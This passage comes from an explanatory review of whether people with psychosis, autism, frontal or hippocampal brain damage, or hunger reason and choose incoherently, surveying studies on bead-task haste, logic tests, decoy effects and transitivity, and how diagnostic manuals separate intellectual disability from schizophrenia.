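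Patients with more severe delusions asked for slightly more beads, but this link disappeared after the researchers allowed for IQ and background. If haste caused delusions, one would expect these patients to ask for fewer. Among the controls, those who reported more psychotic-like experiences did ask for fewer beads, even when the researchers allowed for IQ.

These results come from a single round per person, and everyone saw the beads in the same order, starting with one blue and one red. Anyone who stopped after two beads had no evidence favouring either jar, and may have been guessing or may not have understood the task. Tripoli and colleagues accept that results from the 60:40 version could reflect misunderstanding as well as haste, though they gave everyone a practice exercise. IQ, diagnosis and background together explained only 14% of the variation in the number of beads people drew.

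The word "mediated" suggests a chain of causes, in which psychosis lowers intelligence and low intelligence makes people hasty. But the participants took both tests after they had fallen ill, and other explanations would produce the same figures:

- Low ability since childhood might make people hasty and also put them at greater risk of psychosis. Falling ill would then have no effect on how many beads they ask for.
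- Psychosis might make it hard to concentrate on anything, so that patients do badly on the IQ test and the beads task for the same reason.
- Hasty people might lose marks on the IQ test because they answer too soon, in which case haste lowers the IQ score.

In all three cases, people with lower IQ scores would ask for fewer beads, and adjusting for IQ would shrink the gap between patients and controls. This adjustment can't show which came first, but IQ scores from before the illness would help, as would an experiment that changed one of the factors.

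Participants with more of the genetic variants associated with high IQ asked for more beads. The variants associated with schizophrenia made no clear difference. Because people have their genes before they fall ill, this makes it less likely that the link between IQ and beads is only an effect of being ill. It doesn't show how the genes work, though. They might affect attention, schooling or patience, all of which could influence both tests.

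### Haste that IQ does not explain

A study from the same European research programme reached a different result. Henquet, van Os and colleagues (2022), in *A replication study of JTC bias, genetic liability for psychosis*, tested 1,261 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder, 1,282 of their siblings without such a disorder, and 1,525 controls, in Spain, Turkey and Serbia. They counted only people who decided after a single bead, who made up 52% of the patients, 43% of the siblings and 17% of the controls.

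The odds of deciding after one bead were 5.4 times as high for patients as for controls, and 5.1 times as high after adjustment for cognitive ability, education, age, sex and country. For siblings, the same adjustment raised the figure from 3.8 to 4.2. The researchers did not calculate how much of the difference cognitive ability mediated, but it could explain little, since the adjustment changed the results only slightly.

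The jars may partly explain the disagreement. Henquet and colleagues used a ratio of 85 to 15, so a single bead makes one jar 85% likely. Stopping there is fairly sensible, and it may depend less on ability than keeping track of a long run of beads from 60:40 jars does. The patients had also been ill for an average of ten years, and the study excluded anyone with an IQ below 70.

But the jars can't be the whole explanation. In *Data Gathering Bias*, Catalan, Simons and colleagues (2015) used 60:40 jars with 61 patients in a first episode of psychosis, 26 people with borderline personality disorder (which involves unstable moods and relationships) and 150 controls. They found that 44% of the patients with psychosis decided after one bead, compared with 19% of those with borderline personality disorder and 9% of the controls. The difference between the patients with psychosis and the controls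 remained after they adjusted for IQ. The two groups of patients had almost identical average IQs, 93.1 and 93.5, yet those with psychosis were much hastier. The borderline group was small, however, and 19% of it is only five people.

The two large studies also disagree about delusions. Henquet and colleagues found that the link between haste and being a sibling was stronger in people with more delusional ideas, and they think haste is specifically connected with delusions. Tripoli and colleagues found no such connection among patients. Earlier research doesn't settle the matter. Both teams cite the same two meta-analyses, but Tripoli's team describes the link with delusions reported there as weak, while Henquet's team takes the meta-analyses as evidence that the link is specific.

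A better way to find out whether haste leads to psychosis is to test people while they are well and see who becomes ill. The Dutch survey NEMESIS-2 interviewed a general-population sample three times over about six years. Rauschenberg, Reininghaus and colleagues (2021), in *The jumping to conclusions reasoning bias as a cognitive factor*, used it to study people who had had symptoms of depression, anxiety or mania. Among those with one or two psychotic experiences at the second interview, hasty people seemed more likely to have three or more, or to have sought help for them, by the third interview. The estimated risk ratio was 3.8, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 18.6, so the result is compatible with no effect or a very large one. For people whose more serious symptoms persisted, the estimate was 12.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 239.6.

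The intervals are wide because only 20 people got worse in this way and only nine had persistent symptoms. Participants also did the beads task only at the third interview, after the symptoms had appeared. Rauschenberg and colleagues treat haste as a stable trait, which would make the timing unimportant. But when Catalan and colleagues retested 23 of their hasty patients a year later, only 11 were hasty again.

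Haste is also common among healthy people. In the Dutch survey, 54% of those with no symptoms decided after one or two beads. Even the stricter test in the Spanish, Turkish and Serbian study would be a poor diagnostic tool. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 people have schizophrenia or a related disorder. At the rates in that study, 52 of the 100 people with a disorder would decide after one bead, and so would 1,683 of the other 9,900. Only 3% of those who decided after one bead would therefore have a disorder.

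### Whether schizophrenia has its own logic

In the 1940s, the psychiatrist Eilhard Von Domarus proposed that people with schizophrenia reason in an orderly way but by different rules. He thought they take two things to be identical if they share a property. Mujica-Parodi, Malaspina and Sackeim (2000), in *Logical Processing, Affect, and Delusional Thought in Schizophrenia*, give the textbook example of a patient who believed she was the Virgin Mary because both were virgins. Another patient connected Jesus with a cigar box, and Von Domarus eventually realised that this was because both are encircled, Jesus by a halo and the box by a tax band.

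A blog post, *Schizophrenia and logic* (2014), mentions a patient who hated war and took himself to be Switzerland. On Von Domarus's theory, he reasoned like this:

1. Switzerland is against war.
2. I am against war.
3. So I am Switzerland.

This patient starts from two reasonable beliefs and draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. If Von Domarus was right, then Locke was wrong to think that mad people reason correctly from false beliefs.

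A person who applied this rule to everything would be completely incoherent. The patient would have to believe he was each of the millions of other people who are against war, and also a cigar box, since he and the box are both objects. The psychiatrist Silvano Arieti, who supported the theory, limited it to cases where strong emotion is involved. This limit makes the theory more believable, but it means that the patient reasons by ordinary rules most of the time.

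Early optimism about the theory faded as researchers realised that healthy people also mistake things with a shared property for the same thing, though some kept studying it. Mujica-Parodi and colleagues reviewed the later experiments and thought them inconclusive. Researchers had meant different things by "logic" and tested different kinds of patients, and in some experiments the healthy controls had done so badly that patients could hardly do worse. What evidence there was suggested, much as Locke thought, that patients go wrong more in choosing and judging their premises than in drawing conclusions from them, and that emotional subjects make this worse.

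Owen, Cutting and David (2007), in *Are people with schizophrenia more logical than healthy volunteers?*, tested an idea from the psychiatrist Eugène Minkowski, who thought that schizophrenia damages common sense but leaves systematic reasoning intact, or even strengthens it. They wrote arguments in which logic and common sense conflict. Some were valid but absurd, along these lines:

- Every building talks in a loud voice. Hospitals don't. So hospitals aren't buildings.

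Others were sensible but invalid:

- If the sun comes up, it is in the east. It is in the east. So it comes up.

The participants had to accept the first two sentences of each argument and judge the third. The 17 patients averaged 8.8 correct answers out of 15, compared with 6.2 for the 19 healthy volunteers. The groups had similar levels of education and similar estimated IQs from before the illness.

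These scores are weaker evidence against the idea that madness is illogical than they first appear. Guessing would give 7.5 out of 15, so the healthy volunteers did worse than chance. On the seven sensible but invalid arguments they got only 1.2 right, because they accepted conclusions they knew to be true. The patients got 2.5 right, but guessing would give 3.5, so a patient who ignored these arguments and answered at random would have seemed more logical than the volunteers. Guessing doesn't explain the patients' higher score on the valid but absurd arguments, where they got 6.2 out of 8 and the volunteers 5.1, but a gap of that size could be chance.

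Owen and colleagues also point out that they included no valid arguments with sensible conclusions and no invalid ones with absurd conclusions. Someone who rejected every sensible conclusion and accepted every absurd one would have scored 15 out of 15 without using logic. They think the patients were probably worse at common sense rather than better at logic, though they leave the question open.

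Researchers in Copenhagen later gave the same 15 arguments, and 14 more of the missing kinds, to 38 patients and 38 healthy people. The patients had no advantage, getting 54% of the valid but absurd arguments right against 80% for the controls. When the researchers adjusted for intelligence and other mental abilities, the groups did not differ significantly on any kind of argument. In *Exploring logical reasoning abilities in schizophrenia patients*, 25 patients also did worse than 26 controls, and that difference too disappeared when the researchers adjusted for IQ.

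*Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder* (2013) uses the London result to argue that failures of logic do not define mental disorder. The claim that patients are more logical than other people now looks doubtful, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If patients and healthy people of similar ability make similar mistakes, failures of logic still can't distinguish the two groups.

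### Whether delusions are incoherent

Reasoning tests about beads or talking hospitals don't test the delusions themselves. A man can do well on them and still believe that he is Switzerland. That belief is badly supported, but it is less clear that it is incoherent.

In *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti distinguishes several ways in which a belief can be irrational. It may fit badly with the person's other beliefs, which is a failure of structural rationality. It may lack evidence or resist counter-evidence, which is a failure of substantive rationality. The person may also fail to defend it with reasons or act on it. Bortolotti thinks that delusions typically lack evidence or resist counter-evidence. Some also fit badly with the person's other beliefs. For example, she discusses a woman who said that her husband had died and been cremated four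 years earlier, and also that he was a patient in the same hospital as her.

Followers of Davidson, and perhaps Worsnip, might reply that someone who says such things doesn't really believe them. Bortolotti answers that ordinary people also hold conflicting beliefs, ignore evidence and fail to act on what they believe. A man may say that he has no prejudice against foreigners but refuse to rent a room to one. If we still count his opinions as beliefs, she argues, we should count delusions as beliefs too. On her view, delusions differ from everyday irrational beliefs in degree rather than in kind.

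One objection to treating delusions as beliefs is that people often fail to act on them, and these failures seem hard to explain. A patient may say that the nurses are poisoning his food and then eat his lunch. Bortolotti replies that believing something does not guarantee acting on it, and that illness can weaken a person's motivation. Weak motivation could plausibly explain why a patient stays in bed instead of reporting the nurses to the police, but it explains eating the lunch less convincingly, because eating also takes some motivation.

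Beliefs can also become more coherent while becoming less well supported. Suppose a man believes the secret service is following him, and his sister tells him it has no reason to. He could give up the belief, or he could conclude that his sister works for the secret service. The second response would remove the conflict between his belief and his trust in her, but it would add another poorly supported belief. An examiner who looked only for contradictions would think he was improving.

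Not all delusions are incoherent, so it is hard to use incoherence as a test for them. A well-organised delusion may contain fewer contradictions than the opinions of someone who has no delusions.

### More consistent choices in autism

Autism is a developmental condition, not a mental illness. It begins early in life and affects communication, social interaction and how people handle change. Autistic people are often less influenced by context in tests of perception, for example when finding a small figure hidden in a complicated drawing. In *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions* (2017), Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark asked whether context also has less influence on autistic people's choices.

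Suppose a shop sells two memory sticks, one that lasts longer and one that holds more. The shop adds a third, slightly worse than the longer-lasting one in both respects. Hardly anyone buys the new stick, but its presence makes people more likely to buy the longer-lasting one. If the shop instead adds a stick slightly worse than the higher-capacity one, more people buy the higher-capacity one. Marketers call the third stick a decoy. Someone who changes her choice because of a decoy appears to prefer the longer-lasting stick on one day and the higher-capacity one on the next, although neither stick has changed.

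Each participant saw ten such pairs of products twice, once with a decoy for each product. The 90 autistic adults chose the same product both times more often than the 212 controls did. The difference was 0.6 standard deviations, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about 73% of the autistic group were more consistent than the average control.

The autistic participants were still more consistent after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability, age and gender. Ability could have mattered because the autistic participants averaged 10.8 out of 16 on a test of it and the controls 7.3. The decoy also influenced autistic participants less the first time they saw a pair, so they weren't just remembering their earlier answers. They took longer to choose, 24 seconds on average against 18, but this did not explain their consistency either.

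A more serious concern is that the autistic participants were volunteers on a university research register, while the controls came from a market-research panel. Farmer and colleagues excluded 41 controls for failing simple attention checks, but only three autistic participants. The remaining controls may still have been less careful. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting how often each person chose a decoy, which is nearly always a mistake, and the result hardly changed.

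They also compared members of the general population who had very many or very few autistic traits. Both groups came from the same website, which avoids the problem. Those with many traits were more consistent, but the difference was only about half as large, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out people who reported an autism diagnosis or preferred not to say.

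Consistency may be a disadvantage here. Someone who knows little about memory sticks can learn what is normal from the other products on sale. Some theories treat the decoy effect as a sensible use of such clues. If they are right, the more consistent shopper is ignoring information that could help her. The inconsistent shopper need not be incoherent either, because what she wants may depend on what else is available, as it does for the dinner guest who leaves the last apple.

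This excuse applies less to experiments on framing. *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder* (Shah, Catmur and Bird, 2016) used a task in which a participant receives £50 and is told that she can't keep all of it. She can either keep £20 for certain or gamble, with a 40% chance of keeping the whole £50 and a 60% chance of keeping nothing. In other rounds, the certain option is worded as "lose £30", which leaves her with the same amount. People gamble more often when the certain option is worded as a loss. Each person saw both wordings, unlike in the framing experiments that Stanovich and West reported, so if someone chooses differently under the two wordings, that person's choices really are inconsistent.

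The wording affected the 20 autistic adults less than it affected the 20 controls, who had similar IQs. The gap was 0.8 standard deviations. An earlier study by De Martino and colleagues had found a gap of 3.62 standard deviations, so that result was probably a large overestimate. The autistic participants in the newer study were still more likely to gamble when the certain option was described as a loss.

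*Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts* (Molins, Ben-Hassen Jemni and colleagues, 2024) repeated the task in Spain with 27 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults. The non-autistic adults gambled in 53% of the rounds that mentioned losing and 29% of those that mentioned keeping. The autistic adults gambled in 36% and 31% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

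A small framing effect can result from random choice as well as from consistent choice. A participant who tossed a coin in every round would gamble about half the time whatever the wording. To check for this, both teams included rounds in which one option was clearly better. No one in the Spanish study failed more than a fifth of these, so the participants were not choosing at random.

Molins and colleagues also had the same people play the ultimatum game, in which a supposed partner divides €20 and the participant accepts or rejects her share. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. The autistic participants accepted an average of 21 out of 45 offers, against 14 for the others. The researchers describe accepting as the more economically rational choice, because even €1 is better than nothing. But a player who cares about fairness as well as money can turn down €1 out of €20 without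 contradicting herself, so the groups' different responses to unfair offers don't show that either group was more coherent.

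## Brain injury, and telling unstable preferences from contradictory ones

If someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, their preferences may contradict each other, or they may keep changing their mind. Asking about each pair only once can't show which. For several years, researchers who study brain injury asked only once per pair, and then they found a better method.

The injuries are to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower inner part of the front of the brain, just above the eyes. Strokes, burst blood vessels and tumours can damage it. In *Damaged Self, Damaged Control*, the neurologist Fellows (2010) mentions clinical reports going back decades of people with this damage who could not choose at all or chose on a whim.

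### Counting inconsistent choices

In 2007 Fellows and Martha Farah showed patients and healthy people two foods, two colours or two famous people at a time and asked which they preferred, until each person had seen every possible pair. The researchers then ranked the items by how often that person had picked them, and counted the choices that went against the ranking. If a woman picked strawberries more often than grapes overall, but picked grapes when shown the two together, that counted as one inconsistent choice. A person whose choices contain no cycles makes no inconsistent choices. Patients with ventromedial damage made more of them than either healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

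Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, found the same with fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies. Their 15 patients with ventromedial damage chose more erratically than 8 patients with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. But the groups did not differ significantly when the question had a right answer, such as which of two lines was longer. Low intelligence doesn't explain the result either. The patients with ventromedial damage had an estimated IQ averaging 114, compared with 117 for the other patients and 122 for the healthy group.

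*Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011) used GARP, economists' test of whether purchases are consistent, to analyze choices between amounts of real snacks. Patients with ventromedial damage violated GARP more often. The result is only partly independent of Henri-Bhargava and colleagues' result, because seven of their 15 patients also took part in this study.

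None of these lesion studies tested whether a patient who picked the grapes would pick them again. The natural conclusion at the time was that people need this part of the brain to choose rationally, and *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, a 2019 paper, still cites the studies as suggesting that the region is necessary for consistent behaviour.

### Why counting cycles fails

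Suppose a woman's taste in fruit changes from day to day. On any one day she has a clear order of preference, but over 20 days the orders vary:

| Her order, from best to worst | Number of days |
|---|---|
| Apples, pears, cherries | 11 |
| Cherries, pears, apples | 7 |
| Pears, cherries, apples | 1 |
| Cherries, apples, pears | 1 |

She prefers apples to pears on 12 of the 20 days (60%), pears to cherries on 12 days (60%) and apples to cherries on 11 days (55%). If we ask her about all three pairs on the same day, her choices will never form a cycle. But they can if we ask about each pair on a different day, picked at random. The chance that she chooses apples over pears, pears over cherries and cherries over apples is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.162. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.088. The total chance of a cycle is 0.25, the same as for someone who tosses a coin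 for each choice.

The same thing can happen within an hour if her taste changes between questions. Yet she never has preferences that contradict each other. Attitudes are incoherent only if someone holds them at the same time, and a woman who likes apples best on Monday and cherries best on Tuesday has just changed her mind.

Changing her mind can still cost her money, because a trader could charge her 10p for a swap whenever her taste changed. But he would have to wait for each change, whereas he could plan a series of trades against someone with stable cyclic preferences.

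### The triangle inequality

The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out in 1969 that people often choose differently when they face the same pair again, and suggested defining preference in terms of probabilities. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, turned this idea into a test of whether someone could be drawing on a transitive order every time, even if the order keeps changing. It uses a rule called the triangle inequality:

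P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Here P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A when offered A and B.

To see why the rule holds, suppose a man picks apples over pears 90% of the time, pears over cherries 90% of the time, and apples over cherries only 20% of the time. If his preferences change from day to day but are transitive on any given day, he lacks the first preference on 10% of days and the second on 10%. He therefore has both on at least 80% of days, and on those days he also prefers apples to cherries. So he should pick apples over cherries at least 80% of the time, and switching between transitive orders can't explain the 20%.

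| | Apples over pears | Pears over cherries | Apples over cherries | Sum in the inequality | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman who wavers | 60% | 60% | 55% | 0.65 | 25% |
| The man | 90% | 90% | 20% | 1.6 | 65% |
| A third person | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1.1 | 10% |

The chances of a cycle are based on treating each choice as independent of the others. The third person produces fewer cycles than the woman but breaks the inequality. The third person always prefers apples to pears and pears to cherries, so a transitive order would mean choosing apples over cherries every time, but the third person sometimes chooses cherries. A count of cycles would therefore rank these two people in the wrong order.

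The inequality has to hold whichever items we call A, B and C. With up to five items, any set of percentages that always satisfies it could come from a mixture of transitive orders. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed many experiments that psychologists had designed to produce cyclic preferences, and found that most people's choices were compatible with transitive ones. (The authors of *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026) now apply the same inequality to the answers of AI models.)

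### Asking the same question fifteen times

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making*, used the inequality to find out what was wrong with the patients' choices. Participants chose between two items at a time from a set of five paintings, five brands of chocolate or five gambles. They saw each of the ten possible pairs in a set 15 times, usually over two sessions about a week apart. The researchers also mixed in pairs of other items, each shown only once, so that they could repeat the older count.

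| Group | People | Choices against their own ranking | Significant violations of the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 13 | 9.9% | 0 of 39 tests |
| Other frontal damage | 10 | 9.1% | 1 of 30 tests |
| Healthy | 20 | 5.7% | 5 of 60 tests |

The patients with ventromedial damage again looked less rational than healthy people by the old measure, though the difference was barely statistically significant. By the new measure, none of the patients clearly contradicted themselves. The five violations in the healthy group came from four people, and four of the five involved gambles. Chance alone would be expected to produce up to three such results in 60 tests, and it could also explain the gap between the groups, so this doesn't show that healthy people are less coherent than patients.

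One of the healthy participants was a real example of stable, contradictory preferences. The gambles were all worth $8.80 on average, so a lower chance of winning came with a bigger prize. Three of them looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 28% | $31.43 |
| Gamble B | 32% | $27.50 |
| Gamble C | 36% | $24.44 |

In an earlier version of the paper, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage have more unstable but still fundamentally transitive preferences* (2018), Yu and colleagues report that this person exactly followed a rule Tversky had described, choosing the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the list and the better chance otherwise. Anyone who follows this rule will always choose A over B and B over C, but C over A, which is a cycle. The rule is a reasonable shortcut, since a difference of four percentage points is easier to ignore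 than a difference of eight. The person who followed it had no neurological or psychiatric disorder.

The preferences of patients with ventromedial damage seem to vary more from moment to moment. To measure this, Yu and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for each option until one side reaches a threshold. The model includes random noise, which can push someone towards the option she usually likes less. The noise was higher in patients with ventromedial damage (0.12) than in healthy people (0.09) or the other patients (0.07), and no other parameter differed significantly between the groups. This supports the idea that the ventromedial patients waver, but it is not separate evidence that their preferences are transitive, because the model assumes that each person has an underlying ranking.

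Wavering also fits the old case reports. Yu and colleagues mention Phineas Gage, the American railway foreman who survived an iron bar through his head in 1848, and whose doctor called him "capricious and vacillating". A later patient, known as EVR, would drive along a street for hours trying to decide on a restaurant. Neither description suggests firm preferences that run in a circle, such as preferring restaurant A to B, B to C, and C to A.

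### How much a pass proves

The test is hard to pass for some people and easy for others. To see how hard, Yu and colleagues simulated people who chose in different ways, with five items and 15 rounds:

| How the simulated person chooses | How often the choices satisfy every inequality |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each time | 80% |
| Picks a favourite in each pair at random, then always sticks to it | 12% |
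| Follows Tversky's rule | Never |

The coin-tosser usually passes because every percentage is close to 50%, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. So the test can detect strong contradictory preferences, but a person with hardly any preferences will probably pass.

This matters for at least one patient, who chose between pairs of five paintings and picked the overall favourite over the second favourite in 9 rounds out of 15, the second over the third in 8, and the favourite over the third in 8. These figures are close to those of the woman who wavers over fruit. Across all ten pairs of paintings, someone choosing by coin toss would get results at least this far from an even split about a quarter of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 version's claim that random choice is extremely unlikely for every patient in every category. The same patient's choices between gambles were much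 less random, and three other patients with published percentages chose some items over others every time. Most of the evidence therefore points to real but unsteady preferences, although some patients may have had little preference among some goods.

Someone can also pass although her usual preferences go in a circle. Suppose a woman spends a third of her days with each of these orders:

- Apples, pears, cherries
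- Pears, cherries, apples
- Cherries, apples, pears

She prefers apples to pears, pears to cherries, and cherries to apples, each on two days out of three. The sum in the inequality is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the most it allows. She is coherent every day, but her usual preferences form a cycle. Passing the test means that a mixture of coherent orders could explain her choices, but a weak but genuine cyclic preference could also produce the same percentages.

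Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out another assumption, that each choice is a fresh random draw from the person's mixture of preferences. A man who always chooses in one circle on Mondays and in the opposite circle on Tuesdays contradicts himself every day, but over the two days he picks each fruit in a pair half the time, so he passes the test easily. To catch him, a researcher would have to look at which answers he gave together. A low count of cycles wouldn't prove that someone has stable preferences either, because some random ways of choosing between three options produce few cycles (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012).

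So Yu and colleagues go too far when they say that the patients' preferences are transitive "without exception". They found that none of the 13 showed the strong, repeatable kind of contradiction that the test can detect. This still undermines the older conclusion, because the extra cycles no longer show that ventromedial damage makes people's preferences contradictory.

It is also unclear how specific the instability is to damage in this part of the brain. Patients with other frontal damage went against their own rankings almost as often, which earlier studies had not found. Yu and colleagues suggest that the use of gambles may explain this, since other frontal areas help people judge risk. The number of inconsistent choices also would not reliably identify a patient with ventromedial damage. Only four of the 13 such patients made significantly more inconsistent choices than healthy people,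 and only three did after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The choices were also unlike most that matter in life. Yu and colleagues used paintings and chocolates that people like about equally, which makes wavering more likely and less harmful. Fellows wrote in 2010 that nobody had systematically linked inconsistent choices in the laboratory to what these patients do at home.

### Where damage leaves choices consistent

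Other tasks show how much the result depends on what people are asked. Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, asked 12 patients and 41 healthy people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They counted an inconsistency each time someone valued a payment clearly more when it was further away. Patients averaged 0.75 inconsistencies and healthy people 0.94, which is no real difference. But when participants first had to imagine an event in their own future, patients averaged 1.12 and healthy people 0.61. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that the patients had trouble combining what they imagined with the sums and the dates.

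Brain damage can even reduce a common bias. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021), people learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet on it. Patients with this damage let their previous bet influence the next one less than healthy people did.

Something similar happens with the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences conflict under the standard theory of rational choice, because removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair. One explanation is that people dread the regret of ending up with nothing when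 they could have had a sure million. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* (2014) reports that people with a dementia that affects the ventromedial region don't show this pattern, possibly because they don't anticipate regret. If so, a loss of emotional foresight makes their choices more consistent, and may also lead them to take foolish risks.

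### Damage to the hippocampus

Deciding between two chocolate bars usually means remembering what they taste like. The hippocampus, deep in the side of the brain, is important for memory, so damage to it might make preferences less steady. In *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* (2017), Enkavi, Weber and colleagues tested 31 people who had epilepsy with hippocampal damage, 30 whose epilepsy began outside that part of the brain, and 30 healthy people. Everyone chose between two chocolate bars at a time and also said which of two numbers was larger.

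| | Cycles when choosing bars | Cycles when comparing numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal damage | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| Other epilepsy | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Healthy | 2.8% | 0.1% |

The percentages are shares of all sets of three items, so choosing at random would give 25% on average. Among 16 patients with brain scans, those with more damage tended to make more cycles (correlation 0.68).

The gap between the groups did not grow when related questions were further apart, as it should have if healthy people were consistent only because they remembered their earlier answers. The patients with hippocampal damage also took longer to choose than the others, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Enkavi and colleagues think that these patients have trouble drawing on older memories to work out how much they would like each bar.

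If this is right, the patients' inconsistency is partly a kind of ignorance. They may once have learned how much they like a Bounty, but can't reliably recall it. However, the low error rates show that comparing numbers was far easier than choosing bars, so the patients may just struggle with harder comparisons. Because the researchers counted cycles without repeating each pair many times, they also can't tell whether the patients' preferences wavered or contradicted each other.

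### Hunger

An ordinary change in the body can alter what someone wants without any brain damage. Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*, tested 46 students in Tel Aviv twice, a week apart. They fasted for 12 hours before each visit, but on one visit they got sandwiches before the tests. The students then made 50 choices about how to divide tokens between two accounts, much as the Dutch householders did, and the researchers checked the choices against GARP.

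The researchers had predicted that hungry students would be less consistent, but found no detectable effect. Hunger did seem to affect the students' preferences, because in a separate task those who were hungrier, judging by an enzyme in their saliva, were more willing to gamble for money. But missing breakfast is a mild test, and the result can't show what alcohol, lack of sleep or real starvation would do.

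A student might choose gambles on one visit, when she is hungry, and safe options on another, after she has eaten. Her preferences may be consistent within each visit, but she could appear to contradict herself if an examiner combined her answers from both.

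## How clinicians and courts judge irrationality

Most psychiatrists work from one of two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (now DSM-5-TR) or the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (now ICD-11). Under either manual, a clinician needs more than contradictory beliefs or choices to diagnose intellectual disability or a psychotic disorder. A court also needs more than a contradiction to rule that a person may not refuse an operation.

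### What the manuals require

*DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Intellectual Disability*, which a Macmillan textbook reprints from the American diagnostic manual, lists three criteria. First, the person has deficits in intellectual functions such as reasoning, planning and academic learning, confirmed by both a clinician's assessment and an individual intelligence test. Second, the person can't manage some part of daily life, such as communicating or living independently, without continuing support. Third, the deficits began during childhood or adolescence.

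The ICD-11 entry, which the coding service Find-A-Code reproduces in *6A00 Disorders of intellectual development* (2025), sets numerical thresholds for the first two. Intellectual functioning and everyday behaviour must both be about two or more standard deviations below average, which on an IQ test means a score of about 70 or less. Where no suitable test exists, clinicians rely more on their judgement of how the person behaves.

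The manuals also grade severity differently. In ICD-11, a mild disorder means two to three standard deviations below average, or an IQ of roughly 55 to 70. DSM-5-TR has no IQ cut-offs for severity, as Marazzi, Williams and Ji note in *Intellectual Disability (Intellectual Developmental Disorder)*. *DSM Update Tweaks Criteria For Autism, Intellectual Disability*, from the news site Disability Scoop, quotes wording from the latest revision that clinicians should neither tie the diagnosis narrowly to scores of 65 to 75 nor give it to people who score much higher. So a man with an IQ of 68 who holds a job and runs his household without help should not get the diagnosis, while a man with an IQ of 73 who can do neither might.

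DSM-5-TR describes delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. Its criteria for schizophrenia require at least two kinds of symptom, lasting much of a month, and one of them must be delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech. The patient must also have shown some signs of illness for six months and be functioning well below their earlier level. ICD-11 requires the month of symptoms but not the six months or the decline.

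| | Intellectual disability | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Low test scores and poor everyday functioning | Delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech or behaviour, loss of expression or motivation |
| Onset | Childhood or adolescence | Usually late adolescence or early adulthood |
| Course | Lasting, though people gain skills with support | Episodes or a lasting illness, often after years of ordinary functioning |
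| Breadth | Learning and reasoning on most subjects | Sometimes one theme, though memory and attention often suffer as well |
| Culture | The test must suit people of the person's background | Beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture don't count as delusions |

Suppose two men of 30 each tell a psychiatrist that they have never met their neighbour, and that the neighbour came round last night to apologise for moving their shoes. The first man has needed help with money, reading and buses since he was at school, and he confuses yesterday's events with last year's whatever the subject. The second is an accountant who was well until eight months ago. He can explain a tax return clearly, but he has stopped going to work because of the neighbour. Since both men contradict themselves in the same way, the psychiatrist learns much more from their school reports and families than from the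 contradiction.

English lawyers once separated "idiots" from "lunatics" in much the same way, by asking whether a person had ever had his wits. The modern criteria add standard tests and a third possibility, since someone who loses mental abilities at 60 was not intellectually disabled as a child and may not be psychotic either. ICD-11 excludes dementia from disorders of intellectual development, according to World of Taxonomy's copy of the entry.

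None of these signs is decisive by itself. Patients with a first episode of psychosis also score lower on IQ tests than other people, so a low score in a man of 30 could have either origin. Onset is a better guide than breadth, but it can be hard to establish without school records or surviving relatives. The boundary may also be less sharp than a list of criteria suggests. Esralew (2026), in *Introduction to and Update for the International Classification of Diseases, 11th Revision*, contrasts the separate categories of DSM-5-TR with ICD-11's more dimensional approach, in which clinicians consider where one disorder borders on another and on normality.

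A person can also have both conditions. Researchers usually estimate that schizophrenia is about three times as common in people with intellectual disability as in the general population. Clinicians sometimes miss it because they attribute everything strange about a patient to the disability, a mistake that psychologists call diagnostic overshadowing. They can also make the opposite mistake. When an adult with the language of a young child talks to an imaginary friend, a clinician may take this for a hallucination. Comparing the patient with her own past helps in either case. If a woman who has always enjoyed her day centre now refuses to go because she believes the staff are poisoning her, her lifelong disability doesn't explain the change.

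### Speech that nobody can follow

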